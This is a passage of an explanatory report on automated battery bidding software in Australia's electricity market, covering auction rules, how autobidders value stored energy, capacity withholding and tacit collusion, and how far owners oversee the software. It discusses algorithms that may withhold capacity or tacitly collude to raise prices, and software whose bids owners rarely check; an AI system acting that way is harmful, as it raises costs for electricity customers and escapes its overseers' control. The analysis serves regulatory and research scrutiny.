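# Automated bidders in electricity markets as evidence on multi-agent AI failure

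## How an electricity market sets its price

A wholesale electricity market is an auction in which power stations and batteries compete to supply the grid. Retailers buy electricity there for homes and most businesses, and some large industrial users buy for themselves. The auction for eastern and southern Australia, the National Electricity Market (NEM), opened in 1998 and now clears every five minutes. For many batteries, and increasingly for wind and solar farms, a program called an autobidder computes and submits the offers with little or no human intervention, so programs working for rival owners regularly compete with each other. Economists and regulators want to know how this affects prices. The market also interests people who study AI, because automated agents compete there for real money and outsiders can look up their offers afterwards.

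The NEM's grid stretches over 5,000 km from Port Douglas in north Queensland to Port Lincoln in South Australia, and its customers used about 190,000 gigawatt-hours in the year to November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *What is the National Electricity Market?*. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the auction, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the rules, and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) monitors how sellers behave.

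### Why supply has to follow demand

Customers consume electricity at the moment a plant produces it. A battery can take energy off the grid and return it later, but the wires store none, so any mismatch between output and consumption changes the grid's frequency. Australia's alternating current runs at 50 hertz. The frequency falls when plants produce too little and rises when they produce too much, and a large enough deviation makes equipment disconnect itself and can black out a region. In the NEM, AEMO therefore has to match output to consumption continuously. It sends each generator an instruction every five minutes and, as AEMO's *About the National Electricity Market (NEM)* explains, keeps spare capacity ready for emergencies.

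Customers cut their consumption only slightly when the wholesale price rises. Most households pay a tariff that doesn't change with the hourly wholesale price, so they have no reason to use less when it goes up. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption changes when the price rises by 1%. *How aggregate electricity demand responds to hourly wholesale price fluctuations* (Hirth, Khanna and Ruhnau, 2023) estimates an elasticity of about −0.05 for hourly prices in Germany, so a 10% higher price cuts consumption by 0.5%. The paper attributes even this small response to industrial customers. The wider literature finds a response of the same order of magnitude. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (Kudela, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) pools 4,720 estimates from 462 studies, with data going back to 1934. After correcting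 for journals' tendency to publish strong results, it estimates an elasticity of −0.16 in the short run and −0.38 in the long run, when people have had time to replace buildings and appliances. The short-run estimate is only −0.09 among the studies with the most credible designs. The paper finds no increase in responsiveness since 1934, even with the introduction of smart meters.

Models commonly treat demand as fixed within a single five-minute auction, which does little harm. Over longer periods, the same assumption can be badly misleading. *Price formation without fuel costs* (2024) models grids that run largely on wind and solar power. In its model, even slightly elastic demand cut the share of hours with a price of zero from 90% to around 30%. Simulations that assume demand never responds to price therefore deserve some suspicion.

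### From offers to a price

Each plant offers quantities of power at prices it chooses. The operator accepts offers from the lowest price to the highest until they cover demand. The last offer accepted sets the price, and every accepted seller receives that price, regardless of what it asked for. Economists call this a uniform-price auction.

In a hypothetical market with three plants of 100 megawatts (MW) each, the first offers its power at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh, the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour), the second at $50 and the third at $120. Demand is 180 MW, so the operator accepts all 100 MW from the first plant, 80 MW from the second and none from the third. The second plant's offer is the last one needed, so it sets the price for both plants at $50 per MWh. Over an hour, the first plant earns $5,000 for energy it would have sold for $2,000, the second earns the $4,000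 it asked for, and the buyers pay $9,000 in total.

If demand rises to 199 MW, the price is still $50. At 201 MW, the operator needs one megawatt from the third plant, and the price of all the electricity rises to $120. Those two extra megawatts raise the hourly bill from $9,950 to $24,120. With demand back at 180 MW, losing 21 MW from either of the cheaper plants would also raise the price to $120, which is why holding capacity back can be profitable.

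Paying the first plant $50 for power it offered at $20 is meant to encourage generators to offer power at the lowest price they would accept. A 2024 paper on algorithmic collusion by AEMC staff gives the usual reasoning. A generator that offers its true minimum still receives the higher market price. If it asks for more, and the market price lands between its offer and its minimum, it may lose a sale it would have wanted. Honest offers are therefore the safe choice, and they let the operator run the cheapest plants first. The AEMC staff note that this holds only if the generator cannot predict its rivals' offers or fix them by collusion. They also claim, more doubtfully, that a single price makes collusion less tempting than paying each seller its own bid. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), an empirical study of batteries in the NEM, cites a 2003 analysis by Fabra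 for nearly the opposite view, that repeated uniform-price auctions can help sellers collude because a seller gains less by breaking the arrangement.

Only the last offer accepted sets the price, so a plant's influence on it has little to do with how much the plant produces. Batteries supplied 0.7% of the NEM's generation in 2025, according to the AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026). Yet battery discharge set the price in 46% of evening-peak intervals in the second quarter of 2026, according to AEMO figures in Energy-Storage.news' *‘One market into many’*. A battery's offer is most likely to be near the margin in the evening, when solar output fades and demand peaks.

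### A day in the NEM

The trading day runs from 4 am to 4 am and has 288 five-minute intervals. AEMO's *Spot Market Operations Timetable* (2025) requires each plant to submit its bid stack by 12:30 pm the day before. A bid stack lists up to ten price bands and the number of megawatts offered in each. A battery submits two stacks, one for discharging and one for charging. At 12:30 pm the band prices lock for the whole trading day.

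A plant can rebid, or move megawatts from one price band to another, until the operator runs the auction for a given interval. A battery with bands at $60 and $300 can move 40 MW from the second to the first at five minutes' notice, but it cannot add a band at $70. The ten prices a plant sets the day before therefore limit what it can do in the evening, though ten bands between the price floor and the price cap still leave it many options.

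A generator must submit a rebid as soon as practicable after learning of a material change, and must include a brief, specific and verifiable reason and the time of the event that prompted it. The rules forbid false or misleading bids but allow a generator to rebid on its own expectations. AEMC staff note that this includes expectations that are neither likely nor reasonable. Allowing late rebids helps keep offers accurate when wind drops or machines break, but it also leaves rivals no time to respond.

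The AER counted 5.4 million rebids in 2020 and 73 million in 2025, of which batteries submitted 49 million. Including first offers, the average generating unit went from about 23,000 bids a year to 189,000, or more than 500 a day. New plants explain only a small part of the growth. The regulator attributes most of it to batteries and their automated bidding, helped by an October 2021 reform that based payments on five-minute prices instead of half-hourly ones. Most bids were for frequency services, described below, and only 12 million of the 79 million bids in 2025 were for energy.

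Every five minutes, AEMO publishes the new price and a forecast of prices for at least the next hour. The forecast takes in the latest bids, so each rebid can change the forecast that other bidders respond to. AEMO also publishes a longer forecast, in half-hour steps, to the end of the trading day, with estimates of how much those prices would move if demand or available capacity changed. During the day it publishes each unit's actual output, but it keeps the bids themselves private until the next trading day begins, when it publishes all of them. Even so, according to AEMC staff, some participants and software companies can analyse the published network data well enough to virtually see their competitors' dispatch targets for the rest of the day.

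Prices can fall as low as −$1,000 per MWh, and when they are negative, generators pay to stay on. The cap has been $23,200 since July 2026, when the AEMC raised it from $20,300 (all dollar figures for the NEM are Australian). A second limit applies when prices stay high for long. AEMO adds up the last seven days of five-minute prices, 2,016 of them, and imposes a much lower administered cap if the sum passes $2,225,900, which is an average of about $1,104 per MWh. Eight hours at the full cap would be enough if the week's other prices summed to zero or more. New South Wales crossed the threshold then in force in May 2024. The AER attributes the high prices behind it to commercial rebidding by coal plants, so this kind of market trouble does not depend on batteries.

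### Other markets for the same power

In many countries, electricity is traded in several successive markets before it is used. *Identifying Elasticities in Autocorrelated Time Series Using Causal Mechanism Graphs* (2024) describes Germany's day-ahead auction as the primary mechanism for matching supply and demand. Sellers in that auction commit to deliver electricity in particular periods of the following day. They adjust those commitments on an intraday market as forecasts improve, and the grid operator makes the last corrections through a balancing market close to real time. The NEM has no binding day-ahead auction. Sellers submit bids the day before but can still revise them, and the five-minute auction serves the purposes of all three markets.

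Conditions on a power system can change within five minutes, so AEMO also buys frequency control services. Regulation services adjust output to correct the small drift within each interval. Contingency services cover a sudden loss, such as a power station tripping, and come in versions that act within one second, six seconds, sixty seconds or five minutes. Each service has a "raise" and a "lower" form, which makes ten markets in all. Sellers receive payment for standing ready, whether or not AEMO calls on them, according to the University of Melbourne's *MEInetwork21 Seminar 3 Wholesale markets*. Batteries are very good at this work, but the energy they are already selling limits how much extra output they can promise. A 100 MW battery that is discharging 70 MW can promise at most 30 MW more. AEMO clears energy and frequency services together to find the cheapest combination, so an offer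 in one market can shift prices in another.

### When a line fills up

Transmission lines have limits, and a full line splits one market into two, each with its own price. Suppose the $20 and $50 plants are in the west, where local demand is 60 MW, and the $120 plant is in the east, where demand is 120 MW. With ample transmission, the price is $50 everywhere, as before. If the line between them can carry only 100 MW, the $120 plant must supply the east's last 20 MW, so the eastern price rises to $120 while the western price stays at $50. Eastern customers then pay $70 per MWh more for the imported power than western plants receive for it, which leaves a surplus of $7,000 an hour. The NEM auctions off rights to such surpluses in advance, and traders buy them as insurance against price gaps.

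The eastern plant has also lost its competition. Nobody else can supply those 20 MW, and it could ask for far more than $120.

The NEM has five regions, each with its own price, joined by lines called interconnectors. According to the AER, all four mainland regions shared one price only 32% of the time in 2025, down from 40% in 2023. An interconnector can be full well below its rated limit. The line from Victoria to New South Wales is rated at up to 1,700 MW in that direction, but in January 2025 it was full at an average flow of 150 MW because of constraints in the surrounding network.

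While planned work weakened South Australia's interconnector with Victoria between July and September 2025, the state had to find some frequency services within its own borders, where two companies, AGL and Neoen, own most of the capacity registered to provide them. The one-second "lower" service alone cost $47 million that quarter, out of $73 million for all ten services across the NEM. National average figures for market concentration would have given little warning, because competitors were scarce in one region and for one service.

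### What economists mean by a price that is too high

Suppose the three plants in the first example need $20, $50 and $120 to cover their costs. The second plant could then ask $119 and still sell its 80 MW, because the only alternative is more expensive. A seller has market power when it can profitably raise the price on its own like this. The resulting price of $119 is supra-competitive, meaning that it is above the price competition would produce, which here is $50. Once the second plant asks just under $120, none of the three can gain by changing only its own offer. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

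That account involves no collusion. Tacit collusion requires at least two sellers who deal repeatedly. They keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to respond with low prices if it undercuts them. The difference matters when researchers draw inferences from market data, since a price above the competitive level fits either explanation.

A high price can still be competitive. When supply is short the price should rise, and the NEM relies on those hours to attract investment in new plants. This is one reason why the law directs the AER to consider whether a seller's market power lasts, and why the AER does not treat a brief spike as proof that competition has failed. Many generators also sell part of their output in advance at an agreed price, so they gain less from a spike than their output suggests.

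Many simulations in this field use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In an electricity market, the action is a bid and the reward is profit. Q-learning, a popular version, keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation and comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates.

### Why researchers can learn from these auctions

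The AEMC staff conclude that the NEM has all the conditions under which collusion thrives: a uniform product, high barriers to entry, customers who cannot react, and rivals who meet often and can see one another's strategies. The last condition is a problem for the regulator but useful to researchers. The same bidders meet about 105,000 times a year in each region, under written rules, and AEMO releases their bids after 4 am the next day. Researchers can therefore see everything a plant offered, including megawatts priced too high for anyone to accept, whereas those who study petrol stations see posted prices and have to guess at the strategy behind them.

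Analysts can also rerun the clearing process, because AEMO sells access to an offline copy of the program that clears the market. They can change one plant's bid, keep the others fixed and compute the price that would have resulted. Eschenbaum does this for batteries, using a clearing engine that handles energy and frequency services together, and calculates in dollars how much each changed bid would have affected the profits of the battery's owner and its rivals. Similar studies of other industries generally have to estimate how customers would have reacted, which is almost unnecessary in a five-minute electricity auction.

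The record does not identify the software behind a bid, so Eschenbaum had to match 42 batteries to 11 software providers by hand. It also omits the value an owner places on energy kept for later, which a researcher has to estimate. A rerun holds every other bid fixed, so it can show what one changed offer would have done to the price at 6:05 pm, but not how the other bidders would have responded at 6:10.

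## How software builds a battery's bids

The central quantity in a battery's bidding software is the value of keeping energy for later, which researchers have to estimate from outside. A coal plant's cost of producing another megawatt-hour depends mainly on fuel. A battery's owner has already paid for the stored energy, so the main cost of selling it now is losing the chance to sell it later, which economists call an opportunity cost. This cost changes whenever the outlook for prices changes, which is one reason batteries rebid so much more than coal plants do.

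### What goes into the calculation

An autobidder uses live measurements of the battery, especially its state of charge (how much energy it holds). It also uses AEMO's latest prices and forecasts, and usually the provider's own price forecast. The remaining inputs are the owner's settings, which Eschenbaum lists as limits on the state of charge, warranty restrictions on how heavily the battery can be used, the choice of frequency services, existing contracts and risk tolerance.

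Some contracts set aside part of a battery's power, so the software can trade only the rest. Tesla (2026), whose bidding software is called Autobidder, gives the example of the Victorian Big Battery, which has to reserve power for a scheme that protects the grid.

Fluence (2026) describes similar controls in its rival product, Mosaic. The owner chooses the price bands and can add "soft" constraints, which steer the calculation, or "hard" ones, which rule some actions out. A trader can also enter a bid by hand, giving the price, volume and reason.

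### What a stored megawatt-hour is worth

Whatever the battery sells or buys now changes what it can do in every later interval. A Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, makes this problem manageable by weighing the profit available now against the value of the energy left over. Qin, Lestas and Xu (2024), in *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders*, use one for a battery too small to affect the price. In simplified form:

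Vₜ(E) = max { Pₜ(s − b) − cs + expected Vₜ₊₁(E′) }, where E′ = E − s/η + ηb

- Vₜ(E) is the most the battery can expect to earn from interval t onwards if it starts with E megawatt-hours in store.
- Pₜ is the current price, s the energy sold and b the energy bought, so Pₜ(s − b) is the money coming in or going out.
- c is the cost of the wear from discharging one megawatt-hour.
- E′ is the energy left for the next interval. The efficiency η (eta) is the share that survives each conversion: the battery drains 1/η megawatt-hours to deliver one, and stores only η of each one it buys.
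- "Expected Vₜ₊₁(E′)" is the value of that leftover energy, averaged over the possible future prices according to their probability.
- "max" means choosing the s and b that make the total as large as possible within the battery's power and storage limits.

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the planning period. It assigns a value to any energy left at that point, works out the best action in the last interval, and then steps back to the present. Tesla's and Fluence's code is proprietary, so outsiders don't know exactly how either product does this. Eschenbaum's version for the NEM covers 6 am to 10 pm and values leftover energy at the average overnight price of the previous 90 days. It also counts income from frequency services. Its price expectations depend on the time of day, the current price relative to the region's usual one, the demand that other plants must meet, and how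 full the region's batteries are.

For example, suppose a battery's owner can sell one stored megawatt-hour now for $100 or keep it until tonight, when the price is equally likely to be $80 or $400. Waiting brings in 0.5 × $80 + 0.5 × $400 = $240 on average, so the owner should ask about $240 now. Since the current price is only $100, the battery stays idle. Half the time, the owner will then sell for $80 and earn $20 less than by selling now, even though waiting was the right decision. An owner who dislikes risk might set the software to accept somewhat less than $240.

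Uncertainty can push the figure higher. Suppose the battery also has a last chance to sell, late at night, for a guaranteed $150. If the evening price turns out to be $80, it can wait and take the $150, so the stored energy is worth 0.5 × $150 + 0.5 × $400 = $275. With evening prices of $0 or $480, which still average $240, it is worth $315. The battery can avoid the low price and still benefit from the high one, so a wider spread raises the energy's value even when the average forecast hasn't changed. Qin and colleagues prove that this effect can push the offers of a battery with no influence on the price arbitrarily high unless a price cap, such as the NEM's, limits them.

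### From a value to a bid stack

The software calculates a selling price and a buying price from v, the value of one more megawatt-hour in storage. Selling a megawatt-hour costs c in wear and uses 1/η megawatt-hours of stored energy, so the lowest acceptable selling price is c + v/η. Buying a megawatt-hour adds only η megawatt-hours to storage, so the highest acceptable buying price is ηv.

In the first example, discharge losses don't change the $240, because the battery incurs them whether it sells now or tonight. But if the battery returns 85% of the energy it takes in, each megawatt-hour bought now will earn 0.85 × $240 = $204 tonight on average. Ignoring wear, the battery should buy below $204, sell above $240 and do nothing in between.

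A real battery needs more than one price for selling and more than one for buying. Qin and colleagues show that each extra megawatt-hour in store is worth no more than the one before, since the first would be sold in the best hour and later ones in worse hours. The asking price should therefore be higher when the battery is almost empty than when it is full, and should rise as a single sale gets larger. The software fits these rising prices into the ten discharge bands and the falling purchase prices into the ten charge bands. The fit is rough because the band prices are already locked. To approximate $240, for example, the software may have to split the megawatts between the $200 and $300 bands.

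When new data arrive, the software repeats the calculation for the remaining hours. If the wind forecast changes at 3 pm, the price expected at 7 pm can change too, along with the best time to charge and the energy available in every interval afterwards. Every five minutes, Mosaic can therefore send AEMO new availability figures for the rest of the period that AEMO is planning. Availability can also change because, as Tesla points out, providing frequency services can drain or fill the battery unexpectedly. In a consultation paper, the AER (2026) accepts that batteries revise their bids more often for changes in availability linked to their state of charge than for commercial and technical reasons.

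Many of these rebids achieve little. Only the last one before an interval's deadline enters AEMO's dispatch calculation. SEC Energy's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a submission from a Victorian government-owned company that owns batteries, suggests that a significant share of battery rebids make no material difference to volume or price. Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) compares how much of the available revenue each battery captures and finds no advantage in rebidding more often. Accurate forecasts and rebids made shortly before dispatch matter more. Most batteries use these late rebids to move capacity into lower price bands to make sure it sells.

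### Why a high offer is not proof of withholding

The owner who asks $240 when the market price is $100 isn't trying to raise that price, since the same offer would make just as much sense for a battery too small to affect it. Qin and colleagues nevertheless call any offer above a battery's physical costs "economic withholding", a term that elsewhere can have the more serious meaning of holding back capacity to push the price up. An observer cannot tell from the high offer alone which of the two is happening.

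The paper's abstract calls storage "an honest player", but the model cannot establish this because it assumes that the battery has no influence on the price. The paper proves that an honest battery can make very high offers, which leaves open whether real batteries that make such offers are honest.

Data from California give some reason for doubt. *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the combined battery bids in the state's market from July 2023 to October 2024 with those of an imaginary battery that knew every price in advance. Real discharge offers averaged around US$200 per MWh for most of the day and dropped sharply in the late evening. They came close to the imaginary battery's much steadier bids only at that daily low. Ma and colleagues conclude that operators were mainly reserving their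 batteries for preferred hours, with offers well above what the future value of the energy required.

The comparison is biased against the batteries, as the paper partly acknowledges. The ideal bids are calculated with all future prices known, so they leave out the extra value that uncertainty gives to stored energy. They will therefore often be lower than the bids of an honest operator who has to forecast prices. The data also combine all the batteries in the market, so they don't show what any one owner did.

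Simple error explains part of the pattern. On one August day the price spiked between about 4 and 5 pm, but the average discharge offer fell only from about US$575 to US$550, and the batteries supplied less than 500 MW. Between 6 and 9 pm they supplied more than 2,500 MW, at prices of around US$100. Selling most of their energy after the spike was a poor way to profit from market power, and Ma and colleagues think the operators probably didn't see the spike coming.

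Rigid bidding seems to be common in California. Bonner (2026), in *California batteries missing out on revenue due to suboptimal bidding strategies*, describes a study of 30 batteries in the state by Gridmatic, a company that sells battery optimisation. Many operators left their bid prices and quantities unchanged for long periods. Gridmatic estimates the lost revenue at US$98 million, but this figure compares every battery with the best performer among those Gridmatic runs itself. The observation about static bids is more useful than the estimate, and it shows that a battery can take part in an electricity market without a sophisticated autobidder.

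### What kinds of software are in use

The simplest tools follow fixed rules, such as reducing the megawatts offered when a machine reports a fault. The AER says such rules are already commonly used to keep bids in line with what the plant can physically do. In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly of the energy retailer Flow Power says wind and solar farms have relied on fairly simple bidding software for years because their strategies were simple and their owners didn't want to pay for a trading floor.

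The main commercial products for batteries combine forecasting with optimisation. Fluence's software uses machine learning to predict prices, then searches for the best bids within the market rules, the plant's limits and the owner's instructions. Tesla says its algorithms are based on classical statistics, machine learning and numerical optimisation. Other firms sell a service in which traders work alongside the software, and some large owners, including AGL, have built their own systems.

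It is unclear whether any live bidder in the NEM uses reinforcement learning. Fluence argues that the method is impractical for batteries because it can't reliably respect physical limits such as warranty terms. That is a real difficulty, but an engineer could add a separate program to block any proposed bids that break those limits. Fluence made this argument while opposing new regulation, and it can speak only for its own product. Tesla's list of techniques is too broad to show whether it uses reinforcement learning. The AER reports "some level of complex AI utilisation" in existing autobidders without naming the methods, and expects more machine learning in commercial bidding.

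There is equally little evidence about language models. Tesla says the AI in autobidding software is very different from consumer-facing generative AI and language models. But it also says bidding software "can be instructed to articulate clearly the train of thought" behind a rebid, which is an odd description of a numerical optimiser. A language model may write the explanations, or Tesla may just have worded this loosely. Either way, the products that Tesla and Fluence describe differ greatly from the programs in many simulations, which learn to bid purely by trial and error.

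### How many batteries use it, and whose

Automated bidding accounts for the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable plants and batteries in the NEM, according to the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026). Kelly writes that every large battery uses some kind of bidding platform, because a battery without one would need a large team of traders to stay competitive.

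Two providers dominate. The 42 batteries that Eschenbaum matched to a provider, out of 52 in his data, have a combined capacity of 6.64 gigawatts (GW). Tesla's Autobidder runs 14 of them, with 2.32 GW, and Fluence's Mosaic runs 10, with 2.19 GW, so the two account for about two thirds of the capacity he could trace. Smaller competitors include Wärtsilä, HARD Software, Habitat Energy, Optigrid and Hachicko. The national figures hide large differences between regions:

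| Region | Batteries with a known provider | Providers | Largest provider's share of that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | Fluence, 63% |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | Tesla, 59% |
| Victoria | 12 | 5 | Tesla, 57% |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | AGL (in-house), 29% |

Eschenbaum inferred this from investor documents, owners' public statements and known pairings of hardware with software. He cannot see when an owner switches provider, so some entries may be out of date. The shares matter because rival owners in the same region may rely on the same forecasts and code. Neoen's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a submission from one of the larger battery owners, warns of harm to the market if too many plants depend on one provider without proper separation between them.

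### How much control owners keep

Providers say people remain in charge. Kelly says the battery owner "still holds the pen", and Tesla describes its software as "firmly under human control", working within price thresholds, charge limits and priorities that operators set. Fluence says its customers have traders on shift around the clock, that they often override Mosaic during the day, and that no customer leaves it on its default settings.

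Neoen largely agrees, and calls these systems a "human-driven tool". It sees no clear line between manual and automated bids, because a trader may write a bid and leave the software to fill in the technical fields. But Neoen also objects to a proposed duty to be able to suspend, limit or amend its bidding models at any time, saying it cannot manage a portfolio across several regions and markets without them. An owner in that position can instruct the software but would struggle to do the software's work itself. SEC Energy wants clearer expectations about how far providers should reveal the logic behind their decisions and make bids auditable, which suggests that owners cannot already see everything they need.

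Contrary to the providers, Eschenbaum argues that owners rarely change what the software submits, because the calculations are so complex and the auctions so frequent. He infers this from the difficulty of the task and has no count of overrides.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an owner can choose the band prices, the reserve and how much risk to take, and still leave nearly all of the day's individual bids to the software. Modo Energy finds that batteries using the same autobidder can earn very different amounts. This fits the claim that owners' settings matter, although differences between sites would also contribute.

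People may also intervene mostly on unusual days. Fluence cites several days of extreme prices in June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual and kept to a narrow range of price bands, as evidence of traders at work. Eschenbaum excludes six days of sustained high prices, four of them in June 2025. If the June days are the same ones, his results describe ordinary evenings, when owners had the least reason to intervene.

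Tesla says that customers' audit logs can show whether a human intervened in a rebid, but the public bid record does not include those logs. The AER considers it riskier for software to send bids straight to AEMO when the owner cannot check or adjust them, and it holds the owner responsible for the bids either way.

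## How one seller or several can raise the price without an agreement

A battery's high offer may simply reflect what its stored energy will be worth later in the day. The seller may also be trying to raise the price, either through its own market power or through tacit collusion. New competitors weaken market power fairly directly, but tacit collusion also depends on what sellers know about one another and how they expect rivals to behave.

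### Holding capacity back

The three 100 MW plants from the earlier example have costs of $20, $50 and $120 per MWh. If demand is 180 MW and all three offer their full capacity at cost, the price is $50 and the cheapest plant makes a profit of $3,000 an hour. If its owner offers only 70 MW, the two cheaper plants can supply just 170 MW, so the operator needs 10 MW from the third and the price rises to $120. The owner sells less but earns $100 on each megawatt-hour instead of $30, so its profit rises to $7,000 an hour.

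Holding back capacity in this way is called withholding. The owner can do it physically, by declaring 30 MW unavailable, or economically, by offering it at a price such as $15,000, which the operator does not need to accept. Withholding only 21 MW would raise the price by the same amount and earn the owner $7,900.

Buyers now pay $21,600 an hour instead of $9,000. Of the extra $12,600, the plant that withheld gets $4,000, and the $50 plant gets $7,000 just for selling its full capacity at the higher price. The remaining $1,600 covers the extra cost of running more expensive plants in place of a cheaper one. Each owner would therefore prefer that another owner do the withholding.

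### Sellers the market cannot do without

When demand is 180 MW, any two of these plants can cover it, so the operator can do without the third. When demand rises to 230 MW, two plants can supply only 200 MW, and the operator has to buy at least 30 MW from each owner at whatever price that owner asks. A seller in this position is called pivotal, and only the price cap limits what it can charge. At the NEM's cap of $23,200 per MWh, selling those 30 MW would bring in almost $700,000 an hour.

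The AER looks for pivotal sellers by comparing demand with the capacity of all other sellers, including possible imports from other regions. Queensland's largest supplier, Stanwell, was pivotal 11% of the time in the year to June 2025, down from 27% two years earlier. The largest supplier was pivotal 3% of the time in New South Wales, 2.1% in Victoria and 0.2% in South Australia. In Queensland, the largest supplier was pivotal 70% of the time at 6:30 pm, compared with 1% at noon. During the evening peak, Queensland always needed some output from either Stanwell or its main rival, CS Energy.

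Market shares are a poor measure of this problem. Regulators often summarise them with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The AER calls a market highly concentrated above 2,000. Queensland scores lower than some regions where sellers are pivotal far less often. Its many small suppliers keep the index down, but they cannot replace the output of its two big ones. Imports cannot replace it either, because they are limited to 957 MW and the region's demand is typically above 6,500 MW.

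### How a battery withholds

A battery earns money from the gap between low and high prices, and its own trading narrows that gap. *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues, 2025), a study based mainly at Columbia University, calculates how much a profit-seeking owner would hold back as a result.

Suppose each extra megawatt of demand raises the price by $1, and demand is 100 MW higher for an hour in the evening than for an hour at noon, so the evening price is $100 higher. Using a battery to move 50 MWh from noon to the evening would equalize demand and minimize the total cost of generation. But it would also equalize prices, so the battery would earn nothing. If the battery moves only 25 MWh, a $50 gap remains and it earns $1,250, the most it can make. Its owner therefore withholds half of the socially useful amount.

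The damage is smaller than that suggests, because the first megawatt-hours moved save the most. Moving 50 MWh saves $2,500 in generation costs, and moving 25 MWh saves $1,875. Anunrojwong and colleagues call the ratio of the best possible saving to the actual one the price of anarchy. It is 4/3 here, and they prove that it always lies between 9/8 and 4/3 for a single battery with unlimited capacity. A profit-seeking monopolist with such a battery therefore delivers between 75% and 89% of the possible saving.

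The full model describes American markets, which have a day-ahead auction and a real-time one, and in which demand can differ from the forecast. The battery's behaviour departs from the ideal in three respects:

- It discharges between 33% and 50% less than it should. Withholding is greatest when most other plants are too slow to adjust their output on the day.
- It moves up to half of its expected discharge from the day-ahead auction to the real-time one, so the operator has to schedule more expensive plants in advance.
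- It responds only half as strongly as it should to unexpected changes in demand.

Based on 2023 data, the price of anarchy is 1.15 for Los Angeles and 1.25 for Houston. Competition reduces it quickly, to at most 1 + 1/(n(n + 2)) with n equal batteries, which is 1.125 for two batteries and about 1.03 for five. In the model, a rule against shifting sales to the real-time auction makes matters worse because the battery then withholds more. In its summary of the research, Columbia Business School advises regulators to encourage more batteries before adding rules against market power.

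The model behind that advice assumes that every other plant offers its power at cost, which suits California better than Australia. Anunrojwong and colleagues justify the assumption by citing average mark-ups of only 2.5% to 3.6% in California, where the authorities control generators' offers. They also cite a 2014 paper by Sioshansi, in which storage can leave society worse off when generators behave strategically too. The NEM has no binding day-ahead auction, so the shift between auctions cannot occur there in that form, but withholding can. Another version of the paper, *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (2024), treats distinguishing strategic withholding from prudent battery management as an open research problem.

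### Batteries that belong to larger companies

When the battery in the model withholds power, it has to recover what it loses through a higher price on the power it still sells. An owner that also has coal or gas plants earns the higher price on their output as well, so it has more to gain from keeping a battery idle.

The AER compared seven large batteries in New South Wales in 2025. Two had owners with no other generation, and five belonged to larger portfolios. When supply was tightest, the standalone batteries offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, and the portfolio batteries offered 35%. The AER saw similar differences in Victoria, but they were less evident in Queensland and South Australia.

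Withholding would look like this, but a company may also keep a battery in reserve to supply its customers if one of its generators fails. The AER mentions both explanations and does not choose between them. The comparison includes only two standalone batteries, so a difference in their sites or contracts could also explain much of the gap.

Individual episodes can give clearer evidence. Anunrojwong and colleagues describe an AER report on a 100 MW battery's bidding in March 2023. After a generator failed on 16 March, the battery's operator moved capacity from the price floor to $10,000 per MWh. The next day, after a change in the price forecast, it moved capacity to $15,000. Both offers set the price. The AER concluded that this strategic rebidding made high prices worse, and that it may not have broken any rule.

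Other technologies behave similarly. Even in the tightest conditions of 2025, gas plants priced between 35% (in South Australia) and 59% (in Victoria) of their capacity at more than a quarter above their estimated running cost. Starting a gas plant is expensive, which explains some of this. Black coal plants in New South Wales, which are usually already running, priced only 2.1% of their capacity more than $50 above cost.

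### Why a seller might not undercut

To illustrate tacit collusion, suppose instead that two owners each have a 100 MW plant with a cost of $20 per MWh, demand is 100 MW, and buyers can get backup power for $120 per MWh. If the owners compete, they undercut each other until the price reaches $20 and neither makes a profit. If both ask $120, they share the sales and each makes 50 × $100 = $5,000 an hour. But in a single auction, a profit-seeking owner would ask $119 instead, because it would then sell all 100 MW and make $9,900 an hour.

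Repetition lets the other owner respond to being undercut. Suppose each owner asks $120 until the other undercuts it, then sells at cost forever. An owner's choice between colluding and undercutting depends on three hourly profits: C from colluding, D from deviating (undercutting while the other still asks $120), and P during the punishment that follows. It also depends on the discount factor δ (delta), the value today of a dollar earned in the next round, which lies between 0 and 1.

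An owner that colludes forever earns C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). An owner that undercuts earns D once and P in every later round, or D + δP/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as profitable if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The numerator is what an owner gains on the day it undercuts, and the denominator is that day's profit minus a day's profit during the punishment. With C = $5,000, D = $10,000 and P = $0, the owners can sustain the high price if δ is at least 0.5. With ten equal sellers, each would make only a tenth of the sales at the high price, so δ would have to be at least 0.9.

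In the NEM, sellers' impatience is hardly an obstacle to keeping prices high. AEMO publishes bids after the trading day ends, so suppose rivals need a full day to discover that someone has undercut them. For an owner that discounts future income by 10% a year, a dollar one day later is worth about 99.97 cents, which makes δ about 0.9997. Rivals may detect the undercutting much sooner from five-minute prices. *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, a 2023 research review by Brown, Eckert and Silveira, cites a 2017 paper by Kremer, Weiner and Winter as finding that more frequent auctions make collusion more likely.

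The condition shows only that a high price could last once sellers have reached it. They still have to settle on that price without discussing it, notice when someone undercuts it, and believe that the others will accept losses to punish undercutting. Simulations can test whether learning algorithms are able to do this by trial and error.

### Why a single price can help colluders

AEMC staff think a uniform price makes collusion less tempting than paying each seller its own bid does. In Fabra's 2003 model, the opposite is true, and raising demand in the last example to 150 MW shows why.

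Under pay-as-bid, both owners have to ask $120 to receive it. Each sells 75 MW and makes $7,500 an hour. Either could ask $119, sell its full 100 MW and make $9,900, so only a threat of retaliation would keep both asking $120.

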